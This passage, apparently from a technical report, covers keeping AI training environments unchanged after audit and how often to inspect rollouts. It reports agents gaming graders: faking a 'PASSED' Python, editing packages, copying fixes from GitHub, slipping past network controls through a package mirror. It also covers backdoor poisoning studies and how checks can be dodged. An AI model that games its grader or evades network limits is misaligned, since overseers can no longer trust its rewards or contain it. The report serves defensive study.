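*EXPLOITBENCH* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) combines several of these methods. In this benchmark, agents try to exploit 41 known vulnerabilities in V8, the program that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. Drift is a particular danger for such tasks because a change in a dependency may alter how a vulnerability behaves and cause a working exploit to fail.

Their recipe names the Debian base image by its digest, takes system packages from Debian's dated archive, and gives the build tools a fixed date through the standard SOURCE_DATE_EPOCH setting. V8's source code, its build tools and all its listed dependencies come from the date of the original experiment. Someone who rebuilds the environment years later should therefore get the same software, though a package that changed twice on that date could still differ.

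Lee and Brumley claim only to have pinned every source of drift they identified, so they may have missed some. But each environment comes with nine prebuilt versions of V8, five with the vulnerability and four without, and the grader always tests the agent's exploit on these. The agent can edit and rebuild V8 without affecting them. A dependency that changed how V8 compiles might confuse the agent, but it wouldn't change the programs that determine the reward. The fixed date applies only during builds, so programs still read the real date during a rollout.

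For Terminal-Bench 2.1, the repaired version of the benchmark, Buchanan and colleagues removed outside dependencies where they could and pinned the rest. Removal is better because nobody then has to store or check anything. If the tests in the invoice task need only three holidays, for example, the author could write those dates into the tests and delete the download.

Buchanan and colleagues also recommend that maintainers publish numbered releases, with a digest for each task and a record of what changed. A developer who audited one release could compare its digests with those of the next. If 85 of the 89 digests matched, only four tasks would need a new audit for changed files. The digests wouldn't reveal changes in anything a task downloads while it runs, which is how Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks could drift despite their pinned images.

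### Storing the image instead of the recipe

A pinned recipe still has to run again each time someone needs the environment. The rebuild succeeds only if the archives are still online and still have the right files, and it matches the original only if the author pinned everything. If the developer instead builds the image once, audits it and stores it, every rollout can start from the same bytes.

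A stored image also protects against mistakes in the recipe. The invoice task's recipe doesn't specify a version of the date package, but an image built on 2 March keeps version 2.8.

*SWE-rebench V2* (Badertdinov, Nekrashevich and colleagues, 2026), a collection of coding tasks for training, includes 32,079 tasks with ready-made images, drawn from 3,617 repositories in 20 programming languages. These images contain all the dependencies, so the tests don't need to download anything. The collection also includes more than 120,000 tasks with installation instructions but no images. If those instructions stopped working at 1.2% a month, the rate estimated earlier for container builds, about 13%, or roughly 16,000 tasks, would fail within a year. The failures would probably come in clusters, since all the tasks from one repository share the same instructions. The estimate leaves out installations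 that finish normally but with different packages.

Images take a lot of space to store and time to copy to the machines. Huang and colleagues report that DeepSeek's platform manages petabytes of images and parts of images. In one of their tests, a job took 1.7 times as long when each machine fetched whole images in advance instead of loading the parts it needed. A large laboratory can afford this, but the maintainers of a free collection may not be able to, which may be why so many public tasks come only as recipes.

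DeepSeek's platform builds each container in layers: a base image, the task's own files and a set of tools. Huang and colleagues give each layer its own version, so thousands of tasks can share one base image. But if an engineer updated a shared set of tools, every environment that used the new version would change, even if its base image and task files stayed the same. An auditor should therefore record the version of every layer.

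Even a complete container image leaves out the kernel, the core of the operating system, because containers use the kernel of whichever machine they run on. If the developer upgrades the kernel on the training servers, the environment runs on different software, but its image digest still matches. For tasks that need a complete operating system, such as Android, DeepSeek's platform starts from a stored virtual machine, which has its own kernel. Virtual machines use more memory and start more slowly than containers, so they aren't a practical replacement for every container.

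Test results can also vary by chance between runs of the same stored image. Badertdinov and colleagues ran each candidate task three times and kept it only if the test results were the same. This removes many unreliable tasks, but a test that fails at random one time in ten would still give the same result in all three runs about 73% of the time (0.9³ + 0.1³).

### Closing the network

An image can stay the same while the websites it contacts change, so the next step is to cut off the network. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of 642 coding tasks from real software projects, does this with a "locked protocol". While the agent works, its container can reach only the language model's address. The protocol also disables web tools that run outside the container, which the agent could use to get around the restriction. The images don't contain each project's later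 history, where the agent might find the real fix.

Dan and colleagues introduced these rules mainly to prevent cheating. With the network open, Claude Opus 5 contacted code-hosting sites in 32 of 642 attempts, and in 25 it downloaded the repository that the task came from. Earlier in the project, a leading model had copied published solutions from GitHub word for word in 351 tasks that it passed. When the researchers blocked GitHub, the model passed only 237 of them. Nearly a third of those passes seem to have depended on what was on GitHub at the time.

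Looking up a task's answer online is a drift problem as well as a form of cheating, because the answer may be published after the audit. Suppose an auditor approves a bug-fixing task before any fix is public, and the project's maintainers publish one a week later. A model with internet access can then earn the reward by copying the fix. Nobody has changed the environment's files, but a model trained on the task now learns to search for answers.

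A list of permitted addresses is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because a blocklist can stop only the sites its author thought of. Dan and colleagues contrast their protocol with *SWE-Bench Pro Verified*, a separate repair of the same benchmark that uses a blocklist. Even that blocklist had a large effect, with 186 of one model's passes becoming failures and 15 failures becoming passes.

A package mirror that agents can still reach is also a connection. *Who Grades the Agent?* (Houlamy, Favretto and colleagues, 2026) describes OpenAI's July 2026 incident, in which agents used flaws in a package mirror to get around network controls.

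Some tasks need limited network access. DeepSeek's platform lets the developer set network rules for each container, and an example from Huang and colleagues allows PyPI and blocks npm. This suits a task like setting up a Python project, but an unpinned installation would still get whatever PyPI offers that day. The developer could instead put a small private collection of packages inside the container, so that the model could practise installing software using only versions that someone had already checked.

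### Recorded responses

A developer can keep web content in a task without a live connection by recording websites' replies in advance. *A Survey on RLOps for Large Language Models* (Zhang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) describes a system called Weblica that stores these replies and plays them back during training, so the model can still click through pages.

Recording is easy for the invoice task because its tests always make the same request for the same table. It is much harder when the model chooses what to request. Suppose the recordings cover 95% of the pages a model requests, and a typical rollout requests 20 pages. If the requests were independent, only about 36% of rollouts would have all their pages recorded (0.95²⁰). In the others, the environment has to return an error or contact the real site. An error makes the web look more broken than it is, and contacting the real site brings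 back the problem the recordings were supposed to solve. Poolside's local substitute for httpbin.org, described earlier, has the second problem because it keeps the public site as a fallback.

Other systems aim only to keep live services available. Zhang and colleagues give the example of WebSailor-V2, which limits how fast it sends requests, stores replies, retries after failures and switches to a backup source. These measures should prevent many false zeros during outages. They don't keep the content from changing, and a backup search engine may rank pages differently from the main one.

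### A fixed clock and a fresh start

The developer can also start each container's clock at the audit date and let it run normally. A test that checks for the words "4 months ago" would then keep working, and test certificates would not expire. The 2027 and 2028 trigger dates in the sabotaged NuGet packages described earlier would never arrive. A fault that appears only on the last day of the month would also stay hidden, unless a rollout ran past midnight.

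A fixed clock works best with a closed network. If a container's clock reads 2 March and it contacts a website whose certificate starts in April, the connection will fail because the certificate will not appear valid yet. An open network would also let code get the real date from an outside server. Code that triggers after a delay is harder to stop, because the clock has to move forward for ordinary software to work. A long rollout could still outlast a delay like the one in Sharp7Extend, the package that sabotaged industrial machinery.

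The developer can guard against count triggers by starting every rollout in a new container and, for the invoice task, giving each rollout its own results folder. Reusing containers is faster, but it weakens this protection. For short tasks such as compiling a program, DeepSeek's platform sends each job to a container that is already running, then does what Huang and colleagues call a "best-effort cleanup". If the cleanup missed a file, the next job could read it.

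Old files can also cause grading errors within a single rollout. Dan and colleagues found cases in which an agent's use of Git left compiled copies of the original code behind. The size and timestamp hadn't changed, so Python loaded these copies instead of the agent's repaired code, and the tests checked the wrong program. The grader now deletes such files before running the tests.

When the training system interrupts a long rollout, the environment can also change. Zhang and colleagues describe systems that save a container's state and restore it later. If the restored container is older than the model's transcript, its files will lack edits the model has already made. The model's observations would then differ from those in the audited environment, even with a perfect image and no network. One system, Belayer, prevents this by restoring the container and the transcript to the same point.

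Some behavior that depends on the machine can also be pinned. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, a testing tool set the number of tests to run at once based on the machine, and on some machines it started up to 128 processes, crashed and ran no tests. Dan and colleagues limited it to four processes in 239 tasks. An auditor's small computer and a large training server should then behave the same in this respect, though their processors may still run at different speeds.

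### Grading in a separate container

The model can also change an environment after the audit. In the original version of SWE-Bench Pro, the tests ran in the container where the agent had just been working. Dan and colleagues showed that a simple script could get full marks without editing the project's code, by replacing the Python program with one that printed "PASSED". Closing the network didn't prevent such tampering. Some agents that couldn't download a fix edited the stored copies of packages that the tests would use, or set up a local server that supplied a false version.

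Under the locked protocol, the grader saves the agent's edits to the code, applies them to a fresh copy of the image and runs the tests there. Changes to Python or to stored packages stay in the old container. The researchers confirmed that on all 642 tasks the known-correct solution passes and an empty solution fails. One image lacked a package its tests needed. The researchers fixed this by downloading the package at grading time, so grading with that image can still fail if the download fails.

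A fresh container still has to run the model's code, which can interfere with the tests. Houlamy and colleagues therefore keep the correct answers out of that container. In their system, SplitBench, a separate program sends the test inputs to the container, receives the outputs and compares them with the answers. The researchers converted 180 of 202 tasks from two benchmarks, at a median cost of about $10 each, and the new graders gave the same results as the original ones on 98.7% of attempts.

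The original graders accepted 230 of 429 prepared attacks and the converted graders accepted none, but the researchers had used the same attacks while making the conversions. In a better test, agents that could read the grading code but not the answers made new attacks. SplitBench rejected 75% of these. Most of the rest succeeded because the original tests were weak, which separating the grader doesn't fix, although it does stop a model from tampering with the grader.

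### What freezing costs

Pinning an environment also preserves its flaws. In Terminal-Bench 2.0, the largest changes in pass rates came from repairing flawed tests and instructions that pinning would have preserved. Buchanan and colleagues found that pass rates on five tasks rose from 15% or less to more than 50%, mostly because the old tests had rejected valid solutions. The rate for one of these tasks, polyglot-c-py, rose from 5% to 80%. The five tasks accounted for nearly 63% of the total change across the 28 repaired tasks. If the aim is correct rewards, fixing a bad test can matter more than preventing drift.

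A developer can still repair a pinned environment. The repaired version gets a new number and digest, and someone audits it before training continues. The same applies to security updates. He et al. note that developers often leave pinned packages out of date even when they have known vulnerabilities. An attacker could use such a package to break into a public website, but an outsider can't easily reach one inside a sealed container. The model can reach it, however, and might use the flaw to escape the container, so it makes sense to install security updates between training runs and audit the environment again afterwards.

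*Pinning Is Futile* seems to challenge the whole approach. It reconstructed which versions npm would have installed for a large sample of projects over 12 months, then estimated what would have happened if each project had pinned the packages it named directly. For projects with at least 498 dependencies, counting indirect ones, pinning gave no protection against malicious updates and could increase the risk. These were 26% of the GitHub projects in the sample. The risk can increase because npm tries to share one copy of a package among all the others that need it, but installs extra versions if their requirements conflict. Exact pins cause more conflicts, and the extra versions probably give an attacker more ways in.

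This is a good argument against relying on version numbers, but it doesn't apply to lockfiles or stored images, which also pin indirect dependencies. Another result in the same paper supports pinning them. In a simulation, pinning dependencies in 100 carefully chosen npm packages reduced the average spread of a malicious update by nearly 30%. If those packages could also have passed their complete list of pinned dependencies to other projects, the reduction would have been up to 75%.

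Pinning can also preserve an attack. If a developer had created a lockfile while the malicious LiteLLM release was available, the lockfile would have recorded the malicious file's digest, and every later installation would have required that exact file. Developers can reduce this risk simply by pinning only versions that have been public for at least a week. All the altered versions in the earlier table disappeared within about 12 hours, so this rule would have avoided every one of them. It wouldn't have helped with the NuGet packages, which were public for at least ten months before anyone noticed the sabotage. Pinning does make the clean-up easier, because the developer can search the lockfiles to find every environment that contains a bad version.

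A harder objection is that some tasks need the live web. A model that learns to answer questions about current events from pages saved in March may learn to trust old pages. Buchanan and colleagues acknowledge that freezing an environment makes it less realistic, and that a task that depends on a live service can become easier or harder after the audit. A developer could compromise by using recordings for most rollouts and the live web for a few. Zhang and colleagues describe a similar method for training research agents, WMRL, which trains mostly on simulated results and uses a small number of real ones to correct the rewards. The audit's guarantee still wouldn't cover the live rollouts, so the developer would have to check them more often.

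Freezing can also harm training when the model talks to a simulated user. Many environments use a second language model to play a user, such as a customer who asks for help and answers questions. According to a summary by Zhang and colleagues, *One Frozen Simulator Is Not Enough* (Yu, Tomlin and colleagues, 2026) reports that when models trained repeatedly with one frozen simulator, their training rewards rose while their performance on held-out tests fell. The models became too specialised in dealing with that simulator, which stayed exactly as an auditor would have approved it.

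Part of the problem seems to be that a simulator can be too predictable. *LOGIGEN* (2026) compares two settings of the simulated user's temperature, which controls how much a model's answers vary. At 0.1, the simulated user gave nearly the same replies each time, and the trained agent kept scoring high with that simulator but got worse when a different model, GPT-4.1, played the user. At 1.0, the agent's performance did not decline.

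The choice of simulator matters too. *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants* (2026) finds that assistants trained with an ordinary language model playing the user did well only with that simulator. An assistant trained with a simulator fine-tuned for the role scored highest with every simulator tested, including ones not used in its training.

A developer can vary the simulator's replies without letting the simulator change after the audit. They can store the exact weights of several simulators, set a high temperature and choose one simulator at random for each rollout. The replies will vary, but their probabilities will stay the same, so the environment's behaviour b doesn't change. The auditor has more to inspect, because twenty rollouts spread over five simulators give only about four examples of each. Yu, Tomlin and colleagues also tried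 training a group of simulators alongside the model, which is harder to combine with an admission audit because the simulators keep changing during training.

### Which control closes which route

The table lists the ways an environment can change and the main control for each. The last column shows what can still go wrong after the developer applies that control.

| Route of change | Control | What remains open |
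|---|---|---|
| Someone edits a file at a web address | Private copy with a digest | The copy may contain errors or become out of date |
| A package gets a new release | Lockfile with digests, or a stored image | Someone may have pinned a malicious version |
| A system package changes | Dated archive, or a stored image | A rebuild fails if the archive is offline |
| Someone moves a tag or branch | Commit digest or image digest | Code that the pinned version downloads while it runs |
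| The supplier revises the environment | Numbered release with a digest for each task | The revised version needs a new audit |
| The supplier changes an environment or tool on its own server | Run a stored copy of the code | If the supplier won't share the code, the buyer can compare only its replies |
| A website or test service changes or fails | Closed network with recorded replies or a local substitute | Requests that nobody recorded |
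| A provider changes the judge model | Stored weights on the developer's own machines | The judge may handle new kinds of answers badly |
| A date trigger activates | Clock fixed at the audit date | Delays within a long rollout |
| A count trigger activates | New container and no shared storage or network | Files that build up within one rollout |
| The machine differs from the auditor's | Fixed processor and memory limits, or a stored virtual machine | Differences in hardware and speed |
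| The model tampers with the grader | Grading in a clean container, with the answers kept elsewhere | Weak tests that accept wrong work |
| A rare random fault appears | None, because the fault was already there at the audit | The fault itself, until enough runs reveal it |

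## How often must rollouts be sampled during training, and when?

Pinning and sealing can't fully protect an environment that runs on its supplier's server or needs the live web. A developer who uses such an environment has to keep inspecting rollouts during training. Inspecting every rollout closely would usually take too many resources, so the developer has to decide what share to inspect and when.

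### What a clean admission sample proves

Suppose an auditor reads 300 randomly chosen rollouts of the invoice task before admission and finds nothing wrong. If 1% of all rollouts were faulty, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or just under 5%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of rollouts are faulty. The same calculation gives a limit of about 14% for the twenty rollouts in the earlier example. In general, n clean rollouts give an upper limit of about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is close to −3.

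This limit assumes that the auditor recognises every fault. If the auditor recognises only half of them, the limit for 300 rollouts doubles to 2%. The limit also applies only to the environment the sample came from. An auditor who spreads 300 readings evenly over 147 environments reads about two rollouts from each, which provides almost no evidence about any single environment.

Most importantly, the limit doesn't cover rollouts made after a change. If the supplier changes the grader on 1 April, reading 3,000 rollouts from March would lower March's limit to 0.1% but give no limit for April.

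### A sampling rate for the whole run

The developer can instead sample throughout training. Suppose the training software selects each finished rollout for inspection with probability q, independently of the others. If the selected rollout is altered, the inspector recognises this with probability s. The inspector then catches any given altered rollout with probability qs, and the chance that m altered rollouts all pass is

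(1 − qs)^m

On average, the first catch comes at altered rollout number 1/(qs).

To choose q, the developer first decides on K, the number of altered rollouts that would be too many. Keeping the chance of missing all K at or below 5% requires (1 − qs)^K ≤ 0.05, so qs must be at least about 3/K.

If K = 250, for example, qs must be about 1.2%. An inspector who recognises every alteration must inspect 1.2% of rollouts, and one who recognises half must inspect 2.4%. In both cases, the inspector first catches an alteration, on average, at the 84th altered rollout, and half the time by the 58th.

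| Altered rollouts that would be too many (K) | Share to inspect if s = 1 | If s = 0.5 | If s = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 5.8% | 12% | 58% |
| 250 | 1.2% | 2.4% | 12% |
| 1,000 | 0.30% | 0.60% | 3.0% |
| 8,000 | 0.04% | 0.07% | 0.4% |

If s is below 1.2%, even inspecting every rollout isn't enough for K = 250.

The required share doesn't depend on the length of the run, but the amount of reading does. Each audit round in *Avalon-M1* covered 10,000 to 100,000 sessions, so a 1.2% sample would mean reading 120 to 1,200 sessions every one to three days. At five minutes each, that is 10 to 100 hours. A developer facing 100 hours per round would probably give most of the work to a language model, which might have a different s.

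Zarov and colleagues ran automatic checks on a record of every session, so q was 1 for any fault those checks could detect. They also closely inspected the three highest-scoring sessions in each environment, reconstructing what the model had built and examining what it did. With 147 environments, that is 441 close inspections a round, or 0.4% to 4.4% of the sessions.

Sampling the highest-scoring rollouts is a good way to find false credit, but the formula doesn't apply because the sample isn't random. This method would also miss a grader that had begun to reject correct work, since those rollouts score zero. Adding a random sample would cover both kinds of fault.

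### How many altered rollouts can change a model?

The right value of K depends on how many altered rollouts it takes to do lasting harm. No one appears to have measured this for an environment that changes after an audit, but two poisoning experiments give a rough idea of the number.

In *Backdoors in RLVR*, Guo, Shi and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor in language models by adding 200 prompts to training sets of 8,000 to 13,000 maths, science or coding tasks, without changing the grader. Each added prompt combined an ordinary task, a harmful request, and rules under which a refusal ended the answer before the model had solved the task. Refusing therefore earned no reward, so the models learned to comply with harmful requests when a prompt contained those rules.

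For one 7-billion-parameter model trained on maths, the attack succeeded on 67.1% of harmful requests that came with the rules, compared with 15.6% after training on clean data. An attack counted as a success if any of eight answers was harmful. The two versions had almost the same maths score (65.0% and 64.7%), so a developer who watched only the usual performance figures would have seen nothing wrong.

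The paper gives the poisoned share as under 2%, although adding 200 prompts to the 8,000 maths tasks makes it 2.4%. The number of poisoned prompts seems to matter more than their share. Guo and colleagues found similar effects in training sets of different sizes when that number stayed the same, which supports setting K as a count.

The model attempted each prompt eight times per pass over five passes through the data, so the 200 prompts produced about 8,000 poisoned rollouts. K = 250 is about 3% of that. An inspector would expect to see about 19 poisoned rollouts in the first pass if q is 1.2%. They would probably be easy to recognise, because the rules are long and appear in the prompt.

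In the other experiment, the alteration is much harder to see. In *Fox in the Henhouse*, Liu, Cullen and colleagues (2025) trained models on the Atari games Pong, Boxing and Surround against an opponent that an attacker had supplied. Occasionally the opponent did nothing for four steps. If the model responded with a particular sequence of moves, the opponent began to lose on purpose. The model learned to make those moves whenever an opponent paused, and a later opponent could exploit this to win.

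Depending on the game and the model, the pause triggered the response 31% to 91% of the time. *Fox in the Henhouse* summarises the attack as corrupting 3% of the training data. This figure is the chance that the opponent starts a pause at any given step of normal play, not the share of rollouts affected, so about 95% of games with 100 such steps would contain at least one pause. Almost every rollout is altered, but the attack is hard to recognise because an inspector would see an opponent that sometimes hesitates and sometimes plays badly. An inspector who recognised it in one game out of 1,000 would need to read about 3,000 games for a 95% chance of catching it.

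Catching such an attack early also matters because more training doesn't reliably remove it. Liu and colleagues trained one affected model for another 128,000 steps against normal opponents, and the trigger's success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%.

Neither experiment tested a change after an audit. Guo and colleagues mixed in the poisoned prompts from the start, so an admission audit of 300 random prompts from the maths set would have had less than a one in a thousand chance of missing them all. An attacker would therefore have good reason to add them after the audit. Liu and colleagues' opponent stayed the same throughout training. They also tried choosing when the pauses happened within games, but didn't test an opponent that behaved normally until a certain date.

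An attack might need more or fewer poisoned rollouts to affect a model if they began halfway through training. Sampling with K = 250 would have caught the language-model attack early, but that doesn't show that 250 altered rollouts are harmless.

### Where the formula is too optimistic

The formula assumes that each altered rollout is an independent chance to catch the problem. The software can select rollouts independently by drawing a new random number for each one, but an inspector's mistakes are rarely independent.

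Suppose an inspector always recognises half of the possible kinds of alteration and never recognises the other half. Averaged over all kinds, s is 0.5, so the table gives a sampling rate of 2.4%. But if the environment changes in a way the inspector can't recognise, reading more rollouts won't help. The chance of missing all 250 altered rollouts is therefore about 50%, not 5%. Adding a different kind of check would then be more useful than increasing q.

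Selecting rollouts in whole groups of eight attempts at one task also weakens the sample, although the inspector has to learn about each task only once. 250 altered rollouts would fill only about 31 groups. If the software selected 1.2% of groups, the inspector would read as many rollouts as before and miss all of the altered ones about 69% of the time. It is better to select rollouts individually, then look at the rest of the group when one seems suspicious.

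*Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) discusses a similar problem in outsourced fine-tuning, where a customer pays a provider to train a model and later checks a random sample of the computation. The provider's work is divided into blocks, and if the customer checks a share π of them and an attack affects k blocks, the chance of detection is about 1 − (1 − π)^k. In one example, 1,401 poisoned training samples fit into as few as 22 blocks, and checking 10% of the relevant blocks detects the attack 90% of the time. Checking 10% of individual samples would almost certainly include a poisoned one. An attacker who knows how the blocks are divided will therefore put the changes into as few blocks as possible.

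The formula also counts rollouts, not days. Suppose the invoice task supplies 100 rollouts a day. If a change alters all of them, the 84th altered rollout arrives on the first day. If it alters only the 5% that use a certain library call, the 84th arrives after about 17 days. A four-week run would then contain 140 altered rollouts, and a developer who inspected 1.2% of rollouts with s = 1 would have a 19% chance of never noticing the change. This is consistent with K = 250, because 140 is below 250, but a developer who cares about selective faults needs a smaller K.

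### The delay before a verdict

An inspector needs time to read a rollout, and training usually continues in the meantime. If an environment produces λ altered rollouts a day and a verdict takes d days, another λd altered rollouts reach the model before anyone can stop them. The average total is then

1/(qs) + λd

and keeping the total below K with 95% confidence requires

qs ≈ 3/(K − λd)

If all the invoice task's 100 rollouts a day are altered and a verdict takes one day, qs must rise from 1.2% to 2%. With a delay of two and a half days, no sampling rate is high enough for K = 250, because 250 altered rollouts enter training before the first verdict. A quick check with a moderate s may therefore be better than a careful one with a long queue.

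The rate λ can also rise after a change. Zarov and colleagues' software chose environments by how quickly the model's results on them were changing, to spend less time on tasks the model had already mastered. A fault that suddenly raised or lowered the rewards could look like rapid learning, and the software would then run more rollouts in the altered environment. Developers who use this kind of scheduling can inspect an environment when its share of rollouts suddenly increases.

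### Fixed dates and random moments

Besides sampling rollouts, a developer can check the environment itself, for example by rerunning the reference solution. The table compares possible times for this check, assuming it always detects the change if present.

| Time of check | Average wait if the change comes at a random time | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Once, when the run loads the environment | No later check | Misses every change after loading |
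| Whenever a digest changes | Almost none for changed files | Misses changes on servers, changes to web content and triggers |
| Every T days | T/2 | A supplier who knows the schedule can avoid the checks |
| At random moments, on average every T days | T | Some gaps are much longer than T |
| After the run | The rest of the run | The model has already trained on the altered rollouts |

Checking the environment when it is loaded takes little effort and can catch changes made in the weeks between the audit and the start of training. This check isn't enough on its own, but without it the whole run could use an altered environment.

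Checking rollouts after every digest change is also worthwhile, because most environments' files seldom change. The 305 fixes in *Avalon-M1* averaged fewer than three per repaired repository, and reading 30 rollouts after each fix would have meant reading 9,150 in total.

These checks should cover both the new code and rollouts sampled after the change. After Zarov and colleagues removed future fixes from the code history in one set of coding tasks, an audit found that in 24 of 66 sessions the model had instead downloaded the repository or the published fix from GitHub. Those sessions had an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the others. The repair had worked as intended, but someone who had read only the repair might not have predicted this workaround.

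Checks at fixed intervals find accidental changes sooner, on average, than checks at random times with the same average interval, T. If a change is equally likely to come at any time between two fixed checks, the wait for the next check averages T/2 and is never more than T. With random checks, the average wait is T, however long ago the last check was. Random checks take longer because they leave gaps of different lengths, and a change is more likely to fall in a long gap. If checks are two days apart on average, the average wait is one day for fixed checks and two days for random ones, and about 5% of the random waits would exceed six days.

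Checks at fixed times can completely miss a dishonest supplier's changes. A supplier who knows that the developer checks every second day at noon can alter the environment at one o'clock and restore it two days later at eleven. The environment is altered for 46 hours out of every 48 and passes every check. If checks instead happen at random times, on average once every T days, a supplier who alters the environment for a total of H days escapes detection with probability e^(−H/T). For T = 2 days, six altered days would go undetected about 5% of the time, however the supplier arranged them.

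As a compromise, the developer can divide the run into intervals of length T and make one check at a random moment in each. The average wait is then 7T/12, only slightly longer than with fixed checks, and no wait exceeds 2T. But a supplier who notices a check knows there won't be another until the next interval begins, so this schedule works best if the supplier can't tell when a check happens.

Point-in-time checks often miss brief changes, whatever the schedule. The harmful LiteLLM versions were available for about two and a half hours. Checking once every two days, on average, would give about a 5% chance of a check falling in a period that long.

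Sampling finished rollouts can reveal the change later. Suppose the altered package is available for about two and a half hours, during a run that starts 1,000 rollouts an hour and installs the package afresh for each one. About 2,500 rollouts would contain the altered version, and a 1.2% sample would almost certainly include some of them. If only one environment used the package, and it ran 100 rollouts a day, about ten rollouts would be altered, and the same 1.2% sample would have a 12% chance of including at least one.

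An audit after the run can cover as many rollouts as the developer has the resources to check, and the supplier can no longer react to it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* recommends waiting until the provider has finished whenever possible, because checks during the work can reveal part of the customer's sampling pattern. This suits a customer who can refuse a bad model. A developer who waits until the end may have to repeat weeks of training, so a final audit is better used in addition to earlier checks.

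### Why the sample should come from finished training rollouts

If an inspector runs the environment separately and reads the results, as in the admission audit, those results may not show how it behaves during training. A hosted environment may be able to distinguish the inspector's run from training by the account, network address or model used. Even an environment that isn't designed to evade inspection can behave differently because the inspector's run uses another machine, starts with an empty results folder or makes too few requests to reach a rate limit.

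An inspector who reads finished training rollouts sees what the model learned from, produced under the real training load and on the training machines. The software can also select a rollout after it has ended, so the environment can't behave well only when it will be inspected. *Trusting What You Cannot See* similarly requires the provider to submit a fixed record of its work before the customer chooses which parts to check. For a training environment, the developer should save each rollout where the supplier can't edit it, then draw the random number that decides whether to inspect it.

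*Detecting Silent Faults at the Environment-Trainer Boundary in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that the standard checkers test an environment against its interface or a reference version before training. None of them compares the record of a training run with one kept at the environment. Some look for impossible values, but these can miss an outdated observation whose values are possible. The paper also cites an earlier finding that comparing average rewards fails to detect some deliberate faults, because results vary by chance between training runs.

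The sample should also include rollouts that crashed or that the developer discarded. Zarov and colleagues fixed faults that ended sessions early in 49 environments. If a change makes the environment crash whenever the model uses a certain library call, none of those attempts will be among the finished rollouts used for training. The model will have fewer chances to learn that the call works, and an inspector who reads only the finished rollouts will see nothing wrong.

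The inspector may choose the right rollout and still miss the alteration. In a transcript, a correct repair that scores zero looks much like a wrong repair that scores zero, so s depends on what the inspector compares the rollout with.

### Holding rollouts until someone has inspected them

The developer could avoid the problems of a late verdict by keeping rollouts out of training until the inspector has finished. But the model keeps changing while the rollouts wait. By the time they enter training, they come from an older version of the model, and the update may no longer suit the current one. This lag is called staleness, and developers often measure it in optimizer steps, where each step is one update of the model's weights.

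Many training systems already produce some staleness because they generate new rollouts while the model trains on earlier ones. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* (2026) separates the lag that builds up before a rollout is complete from the lag while it waits to be used. Holding a rollout for inspection adds to the second kind of lag.

Poolside capped staleness at 10 optimizer steps, which its earlier experiments had suggested was a good balance between speed and stability. Its final runs never reached the cap, so there might have been time to hold rollouts briefly before training on them. If a step took 15 minutes, the cap would allow two and a half hours between the start of a rollout and its use in training. A one-hour rollout could then wait up to 90 minutes, which is long enough for an automatic check but not for a person to read it the next morning. A five-hour rollout, like the longest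 ones in *Avalon-M1*, would already be too old when it finished.

Holding rollouts for inspection under a strict staleness cap would therefore remove mostly long rollouts. *Where Does Staleness Accumulate?* warns that rejecting the stalest rollouts may disproportionately remove harder problems, because those take longer. Inspection would then change what the model learns even if no environment had changed since its audit.

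The cap depends on the training method. *GAC* (2026) tested a correction for stale rollouts on models that solve reasoning problems. With the correction, one 8-billion-parameter model scored 53.7% at a staleness of 16, compared with 53.8% with no staleness. Other methods designed for stale rollouts scored 4 to 5 points lower. At a staleness of 32, ordinary GRPO collapsed, while training with the correction remained stable.

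How stale rollouts can be also depends on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. *Scaling Laws for Collapse in Asynchronous GRPO* (2026) found that training Llama models became unstable when staleness multiplied by the learning rate reached a roughly constant value. If this holds for other models, halving the learning rate would allow rollouts to be about twice as stale, but the model would probably learn more slowly.

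Holding back every rollout while an inspector checks a small random sample has limited benefit. Suppose a batch of 256 rollouts contains two altered ones and the inspector checks 1.2% of the batch. The inspector will miss both about 98% of the time, and the developer will have delayed the other 254 for little benefit. The hold only keeps out the λd altered rollouts that would otherwise enter training during the inspection. It is more useful with a fast automatic check of every rollout, because q is then 1 and the software can exclude each altered rollout it recognises.

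After a digest change or a suspicious result, it also makes sense for the developer to hold rollouts from the affected environment and continue training on the rest. In a set of 147 environments of similar size, this would delay less than 1% of the rollouts. If the inspector finds no alterations in the first 30 rollouts of the new version, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 10% are altered, as long as the inspector would recognise the alteration. The environment can then return to training at the ordinary sampling rate, or at a higher one for the first few days. If the inspection takes too long, the developer can discard the 30 rollouts and lose only the compute used to generate them.

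## What should a repeated check compare, and what records make repair possible?

A rollout can score zero because the repair was wrong or because the grader had changed. To tell which, an inspector needs a baseline from the day of the audit. A developer can make the comparison by rerunning the reference solution, replaying stored answers, asking a language model to repeat the audit, or watching the rewards for a sudden shift.

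| Check | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|
| Rerun the reference solution | Changes that break this one correct answer | A grader that has become more lenient, or that rejects only other correct answers |
| Replay stored good and bad answers | Changed rewards for answers like the stored ones | New kinds of wrong answer |
| Ask a model to audit again | Contradictions between files the model can read | Much real drift, and changes on a supplier's server |
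| Watch reward statistics | Shifts that affect many rollouts | Faults in a few rollouts, and shifts that look like learning |

### Rerunning the reference solution

Rerunning the reference solution takes little compute and gives a clear result. For the invoice task, it means running the twelve tests once on the library author's own repair. Buchanan and colleagues set up this check so that Terminal-Bench's maintainers can start it by hand or have it run automatically when someone proposes a change to a task.

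The researchers report that every drift defect they know of breaks the reference solution, so this check catches all of them. That isn't a measured detection rate, because they used the same check to find the drift. They would probably have missed a change that left the reference solution passing. In the main text, they claim only that the check helps with drift that disrupts the reference solution or its grading.

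Suppose an update to the invoice task accidentally removes the holiday test. The library author's repair passes the remaining eleven tests, but so does a repair that ignores holidays. Or suppose one test starts rejecting a library call that the author's repair doesn't use. The table shows the rewards for four stored answers.

| Stored answer | Reward at the audit | After the holiday test disappears | After a test rejects the library call |
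|---|---|---|---|
| Reference solution | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Correct repair that uses the library call | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Wrong repair that ignores holidays | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Empty repair | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither change affects the reward for the reference solution or the empty repair. Poolside's admission check runs only those two, so it would miss both changes. The other two answers reveal one change each.

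### Replaying good and bad answers

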